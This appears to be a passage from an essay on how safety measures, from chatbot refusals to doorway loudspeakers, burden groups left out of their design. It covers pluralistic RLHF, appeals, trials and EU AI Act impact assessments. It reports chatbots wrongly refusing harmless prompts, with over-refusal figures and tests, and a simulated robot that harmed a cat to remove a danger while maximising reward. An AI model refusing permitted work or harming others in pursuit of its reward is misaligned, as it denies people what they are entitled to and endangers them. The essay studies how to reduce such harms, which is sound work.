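The groups' scores need a common starting point before anyone compares them. Only the differences between a reward model's scores affect its predictions, so a group might have the lowest score just because its reward model produces low numbers. Subtracting each group's score for the original language model would give every group the same starting point, though a gain of 1 could still mean more to one group than to another.

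*SharedRep-RLHF* reports that as the minority's share of the data falls, MaxMin-RLHF produces worse answers for that minority, the group it was meant to protect. This is probably because the minority's reward model has too little data to learn from. The paper proposes using everyone's comparisons to help train the part of the reward model that the groups have in common, since different groups share many values.

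Training usually penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model that has mostly learned the majority's habits. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clusters users into a majority and a minority and gives each group its own reference, so the penalty no longer pulls everyone towards the majority.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) divide the welfare a group would get from its own best fixed mix of answers by the welfare it actually gets, and call the result distortion. A distortion of 1 means the group is doing as well as it would under that mix. Their method limits distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of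 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that treated everyone alike. This means the group got about 93% of the welfare its best mix would have given it, instead of 78%.

With enough data, the method's guarantee for each group approaches:

distortion ≤ (β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

The number β is higher when people's choices follow their preferences more consistently. At β = 2 the limit on distortion is about 1.3, and at β = 10 it is about 5. The guarantee gets worse as choices become more consistent because a person who always picks the better option gives no clue about how much better it is. No method can guarantee lower distortion for every possible population. A group whose members share a favourite answer does much better, with a distortion close to 1.

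Adding more groups to the list requires little extra data unless the groups are small. The error for a group depends on how many of its members are in the sample, so a group with 1% of users needs a sample ten times as large as a group with 10% does.

The method also works by giving different users different answers. A chatbot can do that if it has information about which groups a user belongs to, but a loudspeaker gives the same warning to everyone within earshot.

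### What does an absent group value?

All these methods need an estimate of what each group values, and a developer lacks that estimate for an absent group. A group that made no comparisons has no weights in the impact calculation and no reward model, so the max-min rule cannot protect it. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to get realistic estimates of other people's values.

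One possible substitute is for the system to imagine itself in the other's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it kept working, and either could harm the other in a collision. When the researchers trained the robot on this reward alone, it often harmed the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. They then trained it to estimate the cat's situation by imagining their positions swapped and estimating the reward it could expect in the cat's place. The more weight they gave this estimate, the fewer cats the robot harmed, although it took longer to learn to survive.

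This is a sensible guess about collisions, which are bad for nearly everyone, but it is much less reliable when people's circumstances differ. For example, a developer who imagines being woken in a doorway may picture going home to bed, which a homeless person can't do.

A better reply to the objection is to admit the uncertainty and keep several guesses, as in the example where the strict policy's harm to others might be 1 or 16. The developer can then act before it knows the answer. But this works only if the true value is among the guesses, and if nobody has thought of the woman who can't take her dog to the shelter, the guesses leave out her loss. The worst-case version also gives a one-in-a-million guess as much influence as a likely one, so somebody has to decide which guesses to include.

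*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a way to protect people's options without estimating how much they value them. In its example, a robot cook in a shared student kitchen should leave some milk for others and keep ingredients safe for students with allergies. The designer lists things that others might want to do next and rewards the robot for keeping those things possible.

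At the apartment entrance, the list might have five items: sleeping in the doorway, sheltering from rain, waiting for a friend, ringing a bell and walking past. If the strict policy prevents the first three, it still allows two of the five, or 40%, while the open policy allows all of them. With a coefficient of c on that share, the strict policy is worth 10 + 0.4c and the open one 7 + c, so the software switches to the open policy when c is above 5.

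This requires less of the developer, who needs to know only that people sit in doorways, not why. But the developer still has to choose what goes on the list. If it contained ten ways of walking past a doorway and one way of sleeping in it, a policy that stopped people from sleeping there would hardly lower the score. Some actions, such as forcing the door, don't belong on the list.

Protecting options seems the most useful of these replies for people a developer hasn't reached yet, though it is a poor reason not to try to reach them. It is useful because it favours narrow measures over broad ones even when nobody knows exactly what harm the broad ones would do.

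### Exceptions, appeals and alternatives

People can usually explain what they have lost better than a model can predict it. Rules outside the model can give them a chance to explain it, and some of these rules work even for a group that developers know little about.

Exceptions are the quickest change to introduce. The best ones depend on circumstances that are easy to check, so that nobody has to prove who they are. A building's owner could switch off the warnings whenever the temperature falls below freezing, and a man in the doorway would not have to show anyone that he is homeless. An exception for people who apply in advance, like New York's spray caps for fire hydrants, helps only those who have heard of it. If a chatbot blocks questions about dangerous microbes, an exception for verified laboratories restores access for a university but not for a student working at home.

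An appeal should go to somebody who can change the result. The officers at the airport scanners could not. Appeals also help fewer people than their success rate suggests. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 80% of those succeed. The appeals have helped 40 people, and the other 960 still have no answer. To find the others, the developer should check other conversations for the same refusal whenever an appeal succeeds, and have people review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

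People who don't use the system also need to be able to appeal, including someone whose neighbour has asked a chatbot to write about them. If waiting causes most of the harm, as it does for someone who has to leave a doorway tonight but won't get a ruling until next week, the measure should stop until the appeal is decided.

An alternative service can help people the system will keep turning away. A chatbot that won't answer a tenant's question could give the number of a housing adviser, and a building's owner could pay for shelter beds. Suppose the chatbot gives the number to 100 tenants, but only 60 notice it, 40 call, 25 get through and 20 get an answer. The alternative has served 20 people, although a company could easily report 100 referrals. The service should also be open before the refusals begin and accept the people who need it, which for some rough sleepers means accepting their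 dogs.

### Trials that end unless the evidence is good

The gates in Five Oaks were to stay unless a majority of residents objected after a year. A trial can instead end the measure on a fixed date unless its supporters show that it has worked and stayed within the harm limit. The people who benefit from the measure then have to collect the evidence, and they are usually easier to find and better organised than those it excludes. The end date also keeps a temporary measure from becoming the baseline against which people measure later losses.

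The disadvantage is that a useful measure may end because the trial was too small. Suppose the apartment entrance, the surrounding buffer area and two control areas each have 20 crimes a year. If the loudspeaker eliminated crime at the entrance and nothing else changed, the weighted displacement difference would be 20 fewer crimes, with a margin of error of 23, so the trial would not show a clear effect.

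However, a trial across 50 such buildings would cover about 1,000 crimes in each kind of area and could detect a fall of roughly 17%. Individual owners can't run a trial of that size, but a company that sells the same system to all of them can. It would be reasonable to ask the company for those results before the first owner installs the system.

A rule also has to be practical to remove, as Dayton's simple gates were. There may be no way to turn off a rule that a model learned in training, so the developer should keep the earlier version of the model ready to use. The developer should also avoid retraining on data from the trial alone, because people who left during the trial will be missing from it.

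### The duty to assess under the EU's AI Act

Exceptions and trials are voluntary unless a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people before they start using them. As worded in Mishcon's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance pricing. It applies only to systems the Act lists as high-risk.

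The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27* summarises what the assessment must contain: how the organisation will use the system, which categories of people it will affect, what specific harms they could face, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur. The organisation must also send the results to a regulator.

None of this is in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* says organisations must comply with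 Article 27 from 2 December 2027. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to use the final version.

Critics have attacked the Omnibus from both sides. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time.

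The content of the assessment matters more than the date to the people a safety measure excludes. Requiring an organisation to name the categories of people affected is valuable because it provides half of a coverage comparison. But the contents listed above don't include a limit on acceptable harm or a requirement to speak to the people concerned. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses a system, not on the company that trained the model. It probably wouldn't cover a private landlord's loudspeaker or a general-purpose chatbot.

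Some of the advice around Article 27 goes further. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a non-binding note for EU-funded researchers, has a section on participation. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for such researchers that rates likelihood and severity on a four-level scale for each right separately, with no averaging across rights, so a gain in security can't cancel a loss of privacy. Assessors could still overlook a severe loss to 50 people if they rate each right for the public as a whole, so they should rate it for each group too.

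Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI may affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

Measuring harm by group often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or religion. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus allows more organisations to process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias. This makes it harder for an organisation to blame the law for not knowing which groups its system burdens, but the Omnibus doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

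### An acceptance test

After changing a system, the developer has to measure it again to find out whether the change worked. The developer should choose the measurements and the limits beforehand.

| Measure again | The change fails if |
|---|---|
| Harm to the served group, including displaced harm | It could have risen by more than the agreed margin |
| The loss to each affected group, separately | Any group's loss could be above the harm limit |
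| Groups that had no complaint before | Any of them could now be worse off by more than the agreed margin |
| What happened to people who left | The loss is above the limit when everyone who can't be found counts as harmed |
| Exceptions, appeals and alternatives | Too few of a random sample of people turned away got what they needed |

The third row is there because of cases like the fence around the garden, which protected one agent and sent another on a detour.

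"Could" refers to the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the limit on over-refusal is 4% for every group, and the repaired chatbot refuses 3% of the harmless prompts from one group. With 2,000 test prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 3.8%, so the chatbot passes, but with only 300 it could be as high as 5.6%, and the chatbot fails. The rule is designed this way so that a developer can't pass by testing small groups with too few prompts.

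The same applies to safety. Suppose harmful compliance was 0.5% before the change, and the developer has agreed to let it rise by at most half a percentage point. Showing that it stays within this limit takes about 2,500 harmful prompts for each version, even if the change had no effect.

Some of the test prompts should be new, because a developer who has spent months fixing refusals on a known list will do well on that list. Members of the affected groups should write the new prompts after the change, and the developer shouldn't see them before the test. The old prompts are still useful for comparing the system before and after the change.

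The developer also has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. Going back to the previous version would be wrong if that version was worse for the same people. If the targeted warnings at the apartment entrance burden outsiders more than the limit allows, the owner should turn the warnings off until another design passes, not return to the strict ones. If a resident is in serious danger in the meantime, the owner can pay for a guard.

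A pass is valid only while the system and the people around it stay the same. The test should run again after each model update and on fixed dates between updates, since a new group may start using the doorway without any change to the software. The owner and the developer benefit from a pass, so someone independent of them should run the test, and people from the groups that bear the losses should help set its limits.
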